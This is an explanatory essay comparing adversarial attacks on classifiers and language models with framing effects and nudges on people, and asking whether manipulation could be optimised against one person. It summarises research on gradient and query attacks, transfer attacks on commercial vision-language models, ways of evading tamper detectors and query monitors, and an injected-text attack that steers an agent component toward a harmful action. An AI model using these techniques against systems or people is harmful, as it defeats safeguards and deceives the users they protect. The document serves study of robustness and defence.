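# Why adversarial attacks on classifiers are reliable and manipulation of people is not, and whether optimization against one person could change that

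## Adversarial examples and biased judgments: what each does and how success is counted

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the input of a machine-learning system that makes the system give a wrong answer. The best-known attacks target image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. An attacker who knows the inside of the program can take nearly any picture it classifies correctly and find a change, usually too faint for a person to notice, that makes it give a wrong answer. Psychologists and advertisers can also influence people's answers, for example by rewording a question or ticking a box on a form in advance. These methods sway many people and so shift the average of a group, but someone who tries one on a particular person can't be sure what that person will do.

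The reliability gap is the difference between near-certain success on a chosen classifier input and partial success on a chosen person. Some AI researchers worry that it won't last. In the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher who had helped test adversarial images on people, named targeted manipulation as a leading personal fear about AI and imagined video, audio and text generated live for one particular brain. Whether that would work depends a good deal on why attacks on classifiers work so well. Comparing the success rates from the two fields directly is misleading, because they measure different things.

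### Scores, weights and gradients

A digital picture is a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in this research, has 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A classifier takes this list and outputs a score for each of its categories, often a thousand in all. The scores work like probabilities, and the category with the highest score is the classifier's answer.

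Most image classifiers are deep neural networks, which *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) describes as very large collections of simple units with connections of variable strength between them. The strengths of these connections, called weights, determine how the network turns a picture into scores. AlexNet, the network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, has about 60 million weights. Training adjusts the weights over a great many labelled pictures until the right category usually gets the top score, and after that they normally stay fixed.

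Now suppose the picture shows bananas, and someone wants to raise the score for "crocodile". A small change to one of the picture's 150,528 numbers raises that score slightly, lowers it slightly or hardly moves it. The gradient lists how sensitive the score is to each number. Anyone who has the weights can calculate the whole list at once, without testing the numbers one at a time. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the weights. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini describes an attack as the reverse of training, in which the attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the picture to increase the error instead of reducing it.

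### Bananas into a crocodile

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed on purpose, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that a hardly perceptible change could do this to a deep image network. The usual definition has two parts. Start from a picture x that the classifier labels correctly, and look for a change δ such that

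- the classifier gives x + δ a different label, and
- the size of δ stays within a limit ε.

The limit ε is the perturbation budget. It is the most important part of the definition, because without a limit the attacker could trivially succeed by replacing the whole picture with another one.

Wichmann and Geirhos altered a photograph of bananas so that a standard network classified it as "African crocodile", changing each pixel value by at most 1% of its full range. Other changes of the same size to the same photograph produced "baseball" and "power drill". A person looking at any of the altered versions sees bananas. The classifier can also be confident in its wrong answer. In an example from Carlini's talk, a network correctly labels a picture of a tabby cat with 88% confidence, but labels the altered picture as guacamole with 99% confidence.

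More than a decade of work on defences has not removed the problem. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) starts from the same observation as Szegedy and colleagues. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) judge that networks are still far less robust than human vision.

### The disease problem

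A cognitive bias is a systematic tendency of people's judgments to depart from some standard of good reasoning, such as consistency. Because these errors tend in the same direction, they show up in the average of many people's judgments, where random errors would largely cancel out.

The most famous demonstration is in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Tversky and Kahneman gave short questionnaires in class to students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia. One group of 152 read that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes. The first would save 200 people. The second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. A separate group of 155 read the same story, but with the programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the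 first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would.

Both groups had the same two programmes to choose from, since saving 200 out of 600 means that 400 die, and the gambles also match. Yet 72% of the first group chose the sure option, and only 22% of the second group did. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal in other groups, including university faculty and physicians.

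Researchers usually summarize such a result with the average treatment effect, the difference in mean outcome between people who received a manipulation and people who did not. There is no neutral wording here, so each version serves as the other's comparison. If each student is scored 1 for the sure option and 0 for the gamble, the means are 0.72 and 0.22, and the effect of the "saved" wording compared with the "die" wording is 50 percentage points. This is a very large effect for psychology. But no student answered both versions, so the study did not observe anyone switching. Tversky and Kahneman wrote about another pair of problems in the paper that their theory predicts a shift in group data but does not predict a reversal in every individual.

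The disease problem resembles an adversarial example in that a small change flips the answer while leaving the meaning alone. They differ in what counts as an error. The network is wrong to answer "crocodile" because the bananas are still bananas, whereas a student in the disease problem can choose either the sure option or the gamble without making a mistake. The error appears only when the two groups' answers are compared, which shows that the wording affected their choices when it shouldn't have.

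Adversarial examples and biased judgments also differ in how the manipulation is produced. Tversky and Kahneman wrote their question to illustrate a theory of how people weigh gains and losses. Nobody searched through thousands of wordings for the one that would change a given student's answer. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, likewise note that biases and optical illusions in general don't come from an optimization procedure. Wichmann and Geirhos add that the known illusions are very particular pictures, which depend on a certain arrangement of shapes or a certain viewing angle, whereas an attacker can start from any picture.

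### What goes into the success rate

In an attack paper, the attacker works on each test picture separately, and may adjust it over many steps and run several algorithms on it. The picture counts as broken as soon as one change within the budget works. The attack success rate is the share of chosen pictures for which the attacker finds such a change. Many papers report the complement, the share of pictures that the classifier gets right and that survive everything the attacker tries. For one ordinary network, Salvatore and colleagues report 94.78% correct on untouched pictures and 0% under attack. The survival figure is an upper bound on the classifier's robustness, since a better algorithm may later break pictures that survived.

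Failed attempts don't count against the attacker. In a bias experiment, each person sees one wording, once, and every answer goes into the mean, whether or not it went the way the experimenter hoped. If the disease problem were run by the attacker's rules, the experimenter would pick a student, try forty wordings, erase the student's memory after each, and record a success if any of the forty worked. The success rate would surely be higher than with a single wording, and part of the increase would come from the rules alone.

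The two fields also vary different things. Salvatore and colleagues' 0% comes from one network tested on a whole test set of pictures, while the 50 points come from one question put to 307 people. To match an attack paper's measurement, a psychologist would have to give one person a long list of questions and count how many of the answers some rewording could change.

Success rates can differ widely for the same people and the same pictures, depending on whether we count answers or people. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 200 people 48 meaningless patterns that a network had labelled as familiar objects, and asked them to pick the network's label from a pair. People picked it 74% of the time, and 98% of them did better than chance. Zhou and Firestone emphasize the second kind of figure because attention and motivation affect raw accuracy.

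The difference between the fields appeared within one study, in which Elsayed and colleagues showed the same altered pictures to networks and to people. The networks used to build the pictures got none of them right. The people saw each picture for about a fifteenth of a second, and the effect on them was a shift in accuracy. Of the 35 who sorted cats from dogs, 29 were less accurate on the altered pictures than on the clean ones.

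### Three contrasts that get merged

The sentence "attacks on classifiers are reliable and manipulation of people is not" packs together three separate contrasts.

A claim of success can be about a chosen case ("the classifier will mislabel this picture") or a population ("this wording moves the group by 50 points"). The population claim is enough for a company that wants to sell more insurance, but a swindler with one rich victim needs a claim about that person.

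Another difference is certainty. A classifier that labels an altered image of bananas a crocodile today will do the same tomorrow, because the same numbers pass through the same weights. Finding the alteration may take effort, but once found, it works on that classifier every time. A person asked the same question twice may answer differently even if nothing else has changed. Wichmann and Geirhos call human perception stochastic and sequence dependent, meaning that it varies at random and depends on what came just before.

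The last contrast is in how the attacker arrives at the manipulation. In a closed-loop manipulation, the attacker searches by trying something on the target, observing the response and adjusting. The attacker chooses an open-loop manipulation in advance, without reference to how this target responds.

People who merge these contrasts tend to assume that machines go with searching and people go with fixed messages. The pairing is a habit of the two research fields, and all four combinations exist:

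| | Fixed in advance | Searched for, to suit one case |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on a classifier | Universal perturbation: the same faint pattern added to every picture | Ordinary adversarial example: a change made for this photograph of bananas |
| Acts on a person | Disease problem: the same wording for everyone in the group | Tailored confidence trick: a story that the swindler adjusts to this victim |

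*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes a single pattern that, added to almost any natural picture, makes a given network misclassify it. In a test on 50,000 pictures, the pattern changed the label of more than nine in ten for some networks and nearly eight in ten for others. Finding the pattern requires a search over other pictures, but it then usually works on new ones without being changed. A picture that resists the pattern once will resist it every time, so "eight in ten" is the share of pictures whose label changes, not the chance of success on each attempt at one picture.

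A confidence trickster watches the victim's reactions throughout, dropping a story that fails and pressing one that works. Tailoring by computer can be weaker. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) describes research that predicts a person's psychological profile from traces such as Facebook "likes" and then fits persuasive messages to the profile. Such a message suits its reader better than a generic one, but the process is still open-loop if the sender never sees how the reader responds.

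The usual comparison is therefore between diagonally opposite cells of the table, a searched-for attack on a machine and a fixed wording for a crowd, which differ in both target and method. A fairer comparison would stay in the right-hand column.

### Four conditions behind the attacker's success

Explanations of the reliability gap usually cite one or more of four conditions that hold in the standard attack on a classifier but are thought not to hold for people.

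1. Gradient access. The attacker has white-box access, meaning knowledge of the weights, and can therefore compute which way to push every number in the input. Elsayed and colleagues point out that many attack algorithms need this and that nobody has similar access to a brain.
2. Fixed weights. The classifier stays the same while the attacker works on it, so whatever the attacker learned from the first try still holds on the thousandth. A person may be tired, bored or in a different mood by then.
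3. No detection. The standard set-up includes nothing that inspects the input for signs of tampering, and the change is too faint for a human onlooker to raise the alarm. Engineers can add automatic detectors, and Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, tests several on a related kind of altered picture, but the textbook attack doesn't face one. Someone listening to a sales pitch generally knows that it is a sales pitch.
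4. No adaptation. A classifier that has just labelled bananas as a crocodile learns nothing from it, and the same picture will work again. A person who discovers a deception can refuse to listen next time, or warn a friend.

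## Experiments on classifiers: why attacks almost always succeed

Researchers have also run attacks with only one of the textbook attack's four conditions missing. Success rates fall by very different amounts depending on the missing condition, which gives some idea of how much each one matters.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker starts with a picture, its correct label, the classifier's weights and a perturbation budget, which limits how far each pixel value may end up from its original value. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes a toolkit for robustness tests, uses the customary settings of 100 rounds, steps of 2 and a budget of 8, on the usual pixel scale from 0 to 255. Papers write this budget as 8/255 because they rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1. Every round has the same four steps.

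1. Run the current picture through the network and compute the loss, a number that rises as the network gives the correct label less probability.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which has one number for each pixel value.
3. Raise a value by 2 where the gradient is positive, and lower it by 2 where the gradient is negative.
4. Move any value that is now more than 8 from its original back to the limit, and any value outside 0 to 255 back into range. This correction is the projection.

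In symbols, one round is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign ∇L(xₜ, y) )

where xₜ is the picture after t rounds, y the correct label, L the loss, α the step size and Π the projection.

A pixel value of 120 might rise to 122, 124, 126 and then 128, the highest value the attack allows. Later rounds still matter because the network's sensitivity to one pixel depends on all the others, so the sign of the gradient for this pixel may flip as they change. To get a particular wrong answer such as "crocodile", the attacker uses the loss for that label and moves every pixel value in the direction that lowers that loss.

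*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) shows the effect of repetition by comparing PGD with an attack that computes the signs once and uses the whole budget in a single step. A normally trained ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, classified 97.5% of unaltered pictures correctly, 43.0% after the single-step attack, and none after PGD with the same budget. Recent results are similar even when the attacker's task is harder. In *Learning to Verify* (2026), Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested attacks that had to make the classifier put each picture in a specific wrong category, chosen in advance, while also trying to evade a detector. The classifier chose that category between 96.4% and nearly 100% of the time.

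### Why imperceptible changes add up

Borji credits Goodfellow and colleagues with the usual explanation, that networks behave almost linearly over short distances. Suppose a category's score is just a weighted sum, in which the network multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose also that a photograph has 150,528 pixel values, every weight is either 0.01 or -0.01, and each pixel value can change by 2/255.

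One pixel value can then move the score by 0.01 × 2/255, or about 0.00008, which is nothing. But an attacker who knows the sign of every weight can push all the values in the helpful direction at once:

150,528 × 0.01 × 2/255 ≈ 11.8

Someone who picks the directions by coin toss gets pushes that mostly cancel out. Their typical sum grows only with the square root of the number of values:

√150,528 × 0.01 × 2/255 ≈ 0.03

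If the score is a logit, the logarithm of the odds of a category, adding 11.8 multiplies the odds by about 130,000. That would change odds of 1,000 to 1 against a category into odds of about 130 to 1 in favour. Adding 0.03 multiplies the odds by only 1.03.

Both changes alter every pixel value by the same tiny amount, and a person would notice neither. The aligned change is 388 times as strong, entirely because the attacker knows the signs of the weights. Signs chosen by coin toss would produce even a hundredth of 11.8 only about once in 20,000 tries. Ordinary noise practically never lines up with the weights, so a network can cope well with grainy or slightly damaged photographs and still fail against an attacker.

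The weighted sum is a simplification of a real network, and the 0.01 is a round number for illustration. In a real network, the effective weights shift as the picture changes, so the attacker has to keep recomputing them. The difference between 43.0% and zero in the ResNet-18 experiment is roughly what the attacker loses by treating the network as linear. The argument still suggests that an attack needs a very large number of separately adjustable inputs and a way to learn which direction is helpful for each. With 100 inputs instead of 150,528, knowing the signs would make the push 10 times as strong as guessing, rather than 388 times. A one-line question to a person has few parts to adjust, and although a video has many, nobody can directly determine which way to change each one.

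### Attacks without gradients

An attacker without the weights can still send inputs, called queries, and see the outputs. If the system returns its scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making a small random change to an input, then the opposite change, and comparing the two results. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* tested an attack of this kind on the same ResNet-18, and accuracy again fell to zero.

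These attacks take many queries. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) follows the common practice of allowing 10,000 queries per picture and counting the attack as a failure after that. An attacker learns less from each query when the system returns only a label, because most small changes to a picture don't change its label. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) ran two label-only attacks on classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories. Successful attacks took about 23,000 queries with one method and 41,000 with the other, although the classifiers were being monitored for attacks, which may have increased both numbers.

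Gradient-free search also works on networks hardened against attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* describes a search for pictures that one hardened classifier would put in one category and a second in another. The task was easier because the search generated whole pictures and did not have to stay close to an original. In each round, the search tried 22 candidates and used only their scores to choose the next 22. A set of 2,688 searches produced 991 of the 1,008 pictures the researchers needed, and further runs produced the rest.

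Text is more awkward to attack than images, because a word can't be changed by 2/255 as a pixel value can. In *JevAdvBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked Jev, a language model that picks from a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Web services use it for jobs such as screening messages. The attackers could see Jev's answers and probabilities but not its weights. For most kinds of edit, a second language model proposed changes to the input, received a measure of how much each had affected Jev's output, and then proposed more. Hu and colleagues discarded every edit that changed the correct answer, and attacked only questions that Jev had originally got right.

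The attacks flipped 46.3% of these decisions. When Hu and colleagues sent the unaltered questions again, 0.17% of the answers were wrong, so chance explains almost none of the effect. The 46.3% is an average over twelve kinds of edit, and their results varied widely. Swapping in synonyms flipped 9.1% of decisions, while adding a bad argument for a wrong answer flipped 77.2%. Attack papers usually count a question as broken if any attack on it works, and by that rule the figure is 91.5%.

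Hu and colleagues also measured how much of this came from searching. On a sample of 465 pairs of a question and a kind of edit, the first proposal succeeded 13.1% of the time and the full search 43.2%. The search had already succeeded on 29.0% of the pairs within the first 24 queries, about one round for most kinds of edit. So roughly half of the gain came from having a couple of dozen attempts to choose from, which still requires the attacker to see which attempt worked. The rest came from continuing the search with feedback from Jev's earlier answers.

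### Attacks built on another network

The attacker can avoid querying the target during the search by first attacking a surrogate, a model that imitates the target or does a similar job, and then trying the result on the target. Success on the target is called transfer.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, used transfer against commercial AI models that describe pictures. They tried to make a model describe one picture as if it showed the content of another. Their surrogates were four openly available networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers summarizing its content. They altered the first picture over 300 steps until its numbers resembled those of the second, with a budget of 16/255, twice the customary one. They then sent the altered pictures to the commercial models, and a language model judged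 whether the descriptions matched the intended content.

On 100 pairs of pictures, the attack succeeded 60% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 61% against its GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. Adding two more surrogates raised these rates to 73%, 75% and 99%. An older method with a single surrogate succeeded only 0% to 3% of the time, which suggests that a change that fools several networks at once exploits something they share with the target. When changes were limited to 4/255, every method Zhao and colleagues tried was weak against the two GPT models.

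Other attacks also often fail when transferred to new models. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025), the best method averaged a 69.0% success rate across nine defended image classifiers. The edits Hu and colleagues found against Jev flipped 34.0% to 51.7% of correct decisions when reused on eight other models without any further search. Borji studied an inverted attack, which changes a picture beyond recognition while the network still gives it the original label. It worked nearly every time on the network used to build it. On a second network, it worked 97% of the time for handwritten digits, 36% for small photographs and 10% for ImageNet photographs.

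Anyone optimizing a message for a particular person would have to rely on a surrogate, because an attacker has no other model of that person to compute with. Against machines, a good set of surrogates achieves much of what access to the target's weights would, if the budget is generous. This works because the networks resemble each other. How far people resemble networks in this respect is a separate question.

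### Averaging over a random defence

A natural defence is to make the classifier unpredictable, for example by resizing each picture by a random amount or adding random noise before classifying it. The gradient from a single pass and the score from a single query are then both partly random.

When a classifier uses random settings, the attacker can run the same picture through it several times and average the gradients, a method called expectation over transformation. If the noise is independent between passes, averaging over k passes divides it by √k, so 100 passes cut it to a tenth. The part of the gradient that all the passes share stays the same size, and the attacker follows that part. The resulting picture fools the classifier under most of its possible random settings.

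This method has beaten many defences. In *DRIFT* (2025), a defence that applies a series of random distortions and one that compresses the picture as a JPEG both fell below 10% accuracy on two of the networks tested. A defence that cleans the picture with an image generator kept moderate accuracy, and the paper's own defence kept more than 50% on those two networks. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) added averaging to an attack that sees only the classifier's scores. The attack reached almost 80% success against one earlier random defence and about 70% against two others, though averaging over ten passes took ten times as many queries. The paper's own defence, which multiplies the scores by a random factor, held up better. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that its defence lost most of its protection against transferred attacks when the attack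 averaged over eight random versions of the picture.

Some older defences looked strong only because they stopped the attack algorithm from working properly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a defence with a reported accuracy of nearly 40% when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker with that much freedom can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, which leaves a classifier no way to tell them apart. The reported accuracy therefore had to be an artefact, and the paper traced it to numerically unstable code that spoiled the gradients. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) retested several defences that alter the picture before classifying it, using a stronger attack than their designers had used, and every defence failed on every picture.

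Averaging has a limit, because it removes only errors that differ from pass to pass. Zhao and colleagues derive this for their own attack, in which each gradient comes from a random crop of the picture. Averaging over K crops leaves a variance of at most

σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · ρσ²

where σ² is the variance of a single crop's gradient and ρ the average correlation between the crops' errors. More crops shrink the first term towards zero. The second approaches ρσ², so with a correlation of 0.1 the bound never drops below a tenth of the original variance. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) builds a defence on a similar point. It tilts the scores consistently in a misleading direction, and a tilt that is the same every time survives any amount of averaging.

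But randomness has generally been a weak defence for machines. It adds to the attacker's work more than it reduces the final success rate. To average out the noise, the attacker needs a target that will answer the same question many times without changing in between. The same condition would apply to averaging out noise in a person's choices.

### Attacks that include the detector

Suppose that a second program inspects each picture and rejects it if it looks tampered with. Most detectors compute a suspicion score, and an attacker who knows how they do it can treat that score like any other number with a gradient. The attack then minimizes a sum:

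loss for the wrong label + λ · suspicion score

A larger λ puts more weight on avoiding detection. The procedure is otherwise the same PGD as before. An attack designed around a known defence in this way is called adaptive.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested adaptive attacks on four standard detectors, using three datasets of small images. The detectors were set to wrongly reject about 5% of unaltered images, yet they still missed 97% to 100% of the adversarial ones. The researchers then trained their own detector on attacks aimed at it, and it missed 51% to 57%. A version without this training missed 99.8%.

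Training a detector against its own attackers helps, but it may help only against the kind of attack used in training. When the attacker limited the overall size of the change instead of the change to each pixel, about 95% of the adversarial pictures got past the new detector on two of the collections, though only 38% did on the third.

Some detectors do better because attacks that evade them do less damage. *Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (2026) studied networks that help a robot by predicting what its camera will see next. Spoiled predictions are inconsistent in a way that the detector can measure, and an attacker who raised λ far enough to hide this no longer spoiled the predictions. *SpaNN* (2025) found a milder trade-off with adversarial patches, which are conspicuous printed patterns that confuse a network when they appear in the scene. Patches adjusted to escape the detector were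 less effective. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), adaptive attacks got round many patch defences, but one that looks for properties common to all patches remained robust.

A detector therefore seems to have a real chance of working when it measures something the attack depends on. The four standard detectors measured things such as the classifier's confidence, which the attacker could easily restore.

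### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the defence that has lasted best. During training, the engineer runs a short attack on each batch of pictures, then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the attacked versions correctly. Small changes to a picture then move the network's scores less.

The main public leaderboard for such networks is RobustBench, which tests them with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analyses 186 of its entries. The most studied test uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, with the usual budget of 8/255. The best network in this test classifies 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly and 75.28% under attack, so the attacks make it misclassify about one in five of the pictures it otherwise gets right. The 98 networks in this test average 53.44% under attack.

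| Test | Budget | Networks | Mean accuracy, untouched | Mean accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

These are averages over all the entries researchers submitted, including old ones. The best network also gets some of its robustness from a method that filters out small variations inside an already hardened network. *MeanSparse* (2024) introduced this method and tested it with an attack designed to get around the filter.

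Accuracy under attack also depends on which attack the tester uses. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* gives results for four hardened ImageNet networks under two attacks with the same budget. The networks kept 46.5% to 63.9% accuracy under 100 rounds of PGD and 42.2% to 62.3% under AutoAttack.

Hardening a classifier also tends to make it less accurate on untouched pictures. According to Bunzel, the best ordinary network gets 99.5% of untouched CIFAR-10 pictures right, about six points more than the most robust one. On ImageNet, adversarially trained networks score 8.5 points lower on average than ordinary networks of the same design.

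*The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* finds that ten times as much data lowers the attack success rate by about 3.2% on average, and a model ten times as large lowers it by about 13.4%. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson et al. extrapolated from their own networks and predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%. They estimated that human accuracy on the attacked pictures levels off at about the same point, because some attacks within this budget change what a tiny photograph shows. For the best network's 75%, 90% is therefore a better benchmark than 100%. For language models, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* reports that attacks succeed more often when the attacker uses more computing power, even after adversarial training. Attackers currently gain more from extra computing power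 than defenders do, though the paper suggests that larger models might eventually reverse this.

Adversarial training is the clearest example of a defence that makes a network permanently harder to attack. But it doesn't really test whether attacks depend on the weights staying fixed, because the training changes the weights beforehand and they still don't change during an attack. A target that changes between attempts, as a person may, would be a different kind of obstacle.

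### Free retries

A PGD attack produces a hundred versions of a picture on the attacker's computer, and the attacker sends only the last one to the real-world classifier. An attacker who has to query the real system does expose the failed attempts, but this normally has no consequences because the system returns to the same state after each query (a reset). An attacker can retry freely when each attempt starts from a reset and failure does no harm to the attacker.

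If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 500 independent attempts is 99.3%. An input that succeeds against a deterministic target will work every time it is reused, but one that merely got lucky against a target that responds at random still has only a 1% chance of working again. A search that picks the best of many noisy results will select some lucky inputs along with the good ones, so success during the search overstates success on the first real use.

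Wu and Lim (2026), in *Decision Hijacking*, measured this difference. They also attacked Jev, but in the role of a component that chooses a software assistant's next action. The attacker controlled part of a text that Jev read and wanted it to choose one specific harmful action. In each of 510 cases, the search could use 24 queries and 72 variations in wording. Over the search, the highest probability found for the harmful action rose from 0.043 to 0.084. Wu and Lim then sent the best text for each case five more times, unchanged, and counted a success only if Jev chose the harmful action at least three times. By that standard, successes rose from 9 cases (1.8%) to 18 (3.5%). One case passed this test partway through the search but failed it at the end.

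Hu and colleagues got 46.3% from the same version of the same model, and they too confirmed their results with fresh calls. Their second language model could write almost anything, and many of their attacks succeeded if they produced any wrong answer. Wu and Lim's search had a short list of options and only one acceptable outcome. Free retries and feedback help only if at least one permitted input works.

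Blocking retries can be very effective. A query attack sends thousands of nearly identical pictures, so a system that remembers past queries can recognize the pattern. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* tested two such monitors against label-only attacks on ImageNet classifiers. The attacks got past an older monitor in 35% and 55% of cases, using the tens of thousands of queries mentioned earlier. None of them got past the newer one. An attack designed to evade monitors of this kind succeeded only by adding so much noise that the change was no longer small. In these experiments, this kind of memory is the closest thing to a victim who learns. It doesn't stop attackers who have the weights or work on a surrogate, because they do their trial and error outside the monitored system.

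Attackers get another kind of retry when a defence becomes public. If the usual algorithm fails, they can study the defence and write a new attack against it, and many published defences have been broken this way. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can do this without human help. If they can, these retries would take little effort too.

### How deterministic the attacks are

The near-certain success described at the start of this section applies only when the attacker has an exact copy of an unhardened network and delivers the altered input digitally. Even then, the attacker becomes certain by checking that the input works before using it. In other settings an attack may or may not succeed, for several reasons.

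When an attack fails to transfer, the target may still be deterministic. The attacker is uncertain because they don't know enough about the target, and a few queries would show whether the attack works.

Most language models choose each word at random from a list of probabilities, so the same input can lead to different answers. The amount of randomness varies a lot, and in Jev's case it is small. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, four of 2,388 repeated calls with unaltered questions gave a wrong answer. In Wu and Lim's final check of 510 cases, the attack never worked in 488 and worked on most of the calls in 18. In the other four, it worked once or twice in five calls. Nearly all of the variation was therefore between cases rather than between repeated calls with the same input.

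In a physical attack, the network sees the attacker's work through a camera. A printed patch looks different as distance, angle and lighting change, so each photograph of it is a new input to the network. The attacker can average over simulated views while designing the patch, just as with a random defence, but cannot choose the view when the patch is used. Success is therefore measured as the share of photographs in which the attack works.

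Finally, the target may have changed since the attacker prepared the input. Zhao and colleagues note that companies keep updating their commercial models, so the success rates may not hold for later versions. The earlier method that they improved on had succeeded more than 90% of the time against models such as GPT-4o, but in their own tests it succeeded 40% of the time against GPT-6 Astra.

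## Experiments with one fixed manipulation: how far people shift

Experimenters who study people usually try the same wording, default or trick on every participant. Some manipulations shift almost nobody, some shift a modest share of people, and some shift nearly everyone.

### Giving the same person both versions

In the disease problem, each student saw only one wording. To find out who would switch answers, an experimenter has to show each person both wordings, usually some time apart, and count the people whose answers change.

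That count is hard to interpret. People who remember their first answer may repeat it to be consistent, which hides an effect of the wording. People who were nearly indifferent might have switched even if the wording had stayed the same. Suppose that of 100 people, 35 switch in the direction the theory predicts, 10 switch the other way, and 55 give the same answer twice. The average effect is then 25 percentage points, although 45 people changed their answers, some for reasons unrelated to the wording. Asking a second group the same wording twice would measure how often people switch because of choice noise alone.

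### Accepting a default

A default is the option people get if they don't choose another, such as a box that a website has already ticked. Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths tested a default in 2023 with a game that *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) describes in detail. The player sees a table in which each column is a basket and each row is a type of prize with a known value. Each cell shows how many of that prize the basket holds, but the cells start out covered. The player can uncover cells, losing 2 points for each, and then picks one basket and collects the value of its prizes.

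Each person played 32 scored games. In half of them, the player was offered a default basket at the start and could accept it or decline it and play as usual. The default was the basket with the most prizes in total, regardless of their value. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) reports that people ended up with this basket 51% of the time when it wasn't suggested and 88% of the time when it was the default. These are averages over players and games, so they don't show how many people there were whose choices the default changed.

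Accepting was also sensible, since average earnings rose from 161 to 175 points, and the best possible strategy earns about 184. A default that worked against the player might be less effective once players caught on, but they couldn't have caught on quickly, because they had to decide whether to accept before uncovering anything.

Other defaults have smaller effects on average. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* pools 14 of them and finds an effect of d = 0.58, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.17 to 1.00. The measure d is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, which lets researchers combine studies with different outcomes. A common formula converts d into a difference in logits, which can then be expressed as shares of people. If half of a group would choose an option anyway, d = 0.58 corresponds to about 74% choosing it, with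 a confidence interval from 58% to 86%.

### The dispute over nudges

Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change to how a choice is presented that doesn't remove any options. Other nudges include reminders, rearranged menus and messages about what most people do. A 2022 meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues combined 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average effect of d = 0.43. By the same conversion, an effect of that size would raise the share of people choosing an option from 50% to about 69%.

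However, studies with positive results are more likely to be published. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data, averaging over several models of how results are selected for publication. It estimated d = 0.04 (95% credible interval 0.00 to 0.14), which would raise a rate of 50% to about 52%. Keeping only the most precise result from each study that had several raised the estimate to 0.11. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) applied three other corrections and got -0.01, 0.07 and 0.08.

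Maier and colleagues' title is easy to misread. They explain in *Rejoinder*, on Bayesian Spectacles, that the data overall favoured neither an average effect nor the absence of one. There was strong evidence that nudges that supply information have an average effect of zero, but the evidence was inconclusive for nudges that change the structure of the options, which include defaults.

Both reanalyses also found that effects vary a lot between studies. Szaszi and colleagues name defaults as an exception to their pessimism, but *Framing the Default* counts 223 defaults among the 447 effects. An exception covering half of the data is hard to reconcile with an overall average near zero, so this part of the dispute looks far from settled.

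Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) disputes the corrections. Of the published estimates, 91% are positive. The correction models assume that true effects follow a symmetric bell curve, so a curve centred near zero implies many negative effects that nobody published. Those studies may exist, or it may be that most nudges do very little, a few do a lot, and hardly any backfire. The published data don't show which is true. Replication Index therefore averages only the positive half of each fitted curve, and gets 0.26 using Maier and colleagues' method and 0.44 using a method like the one behind Szaszi and colleagues' lowest estimate.

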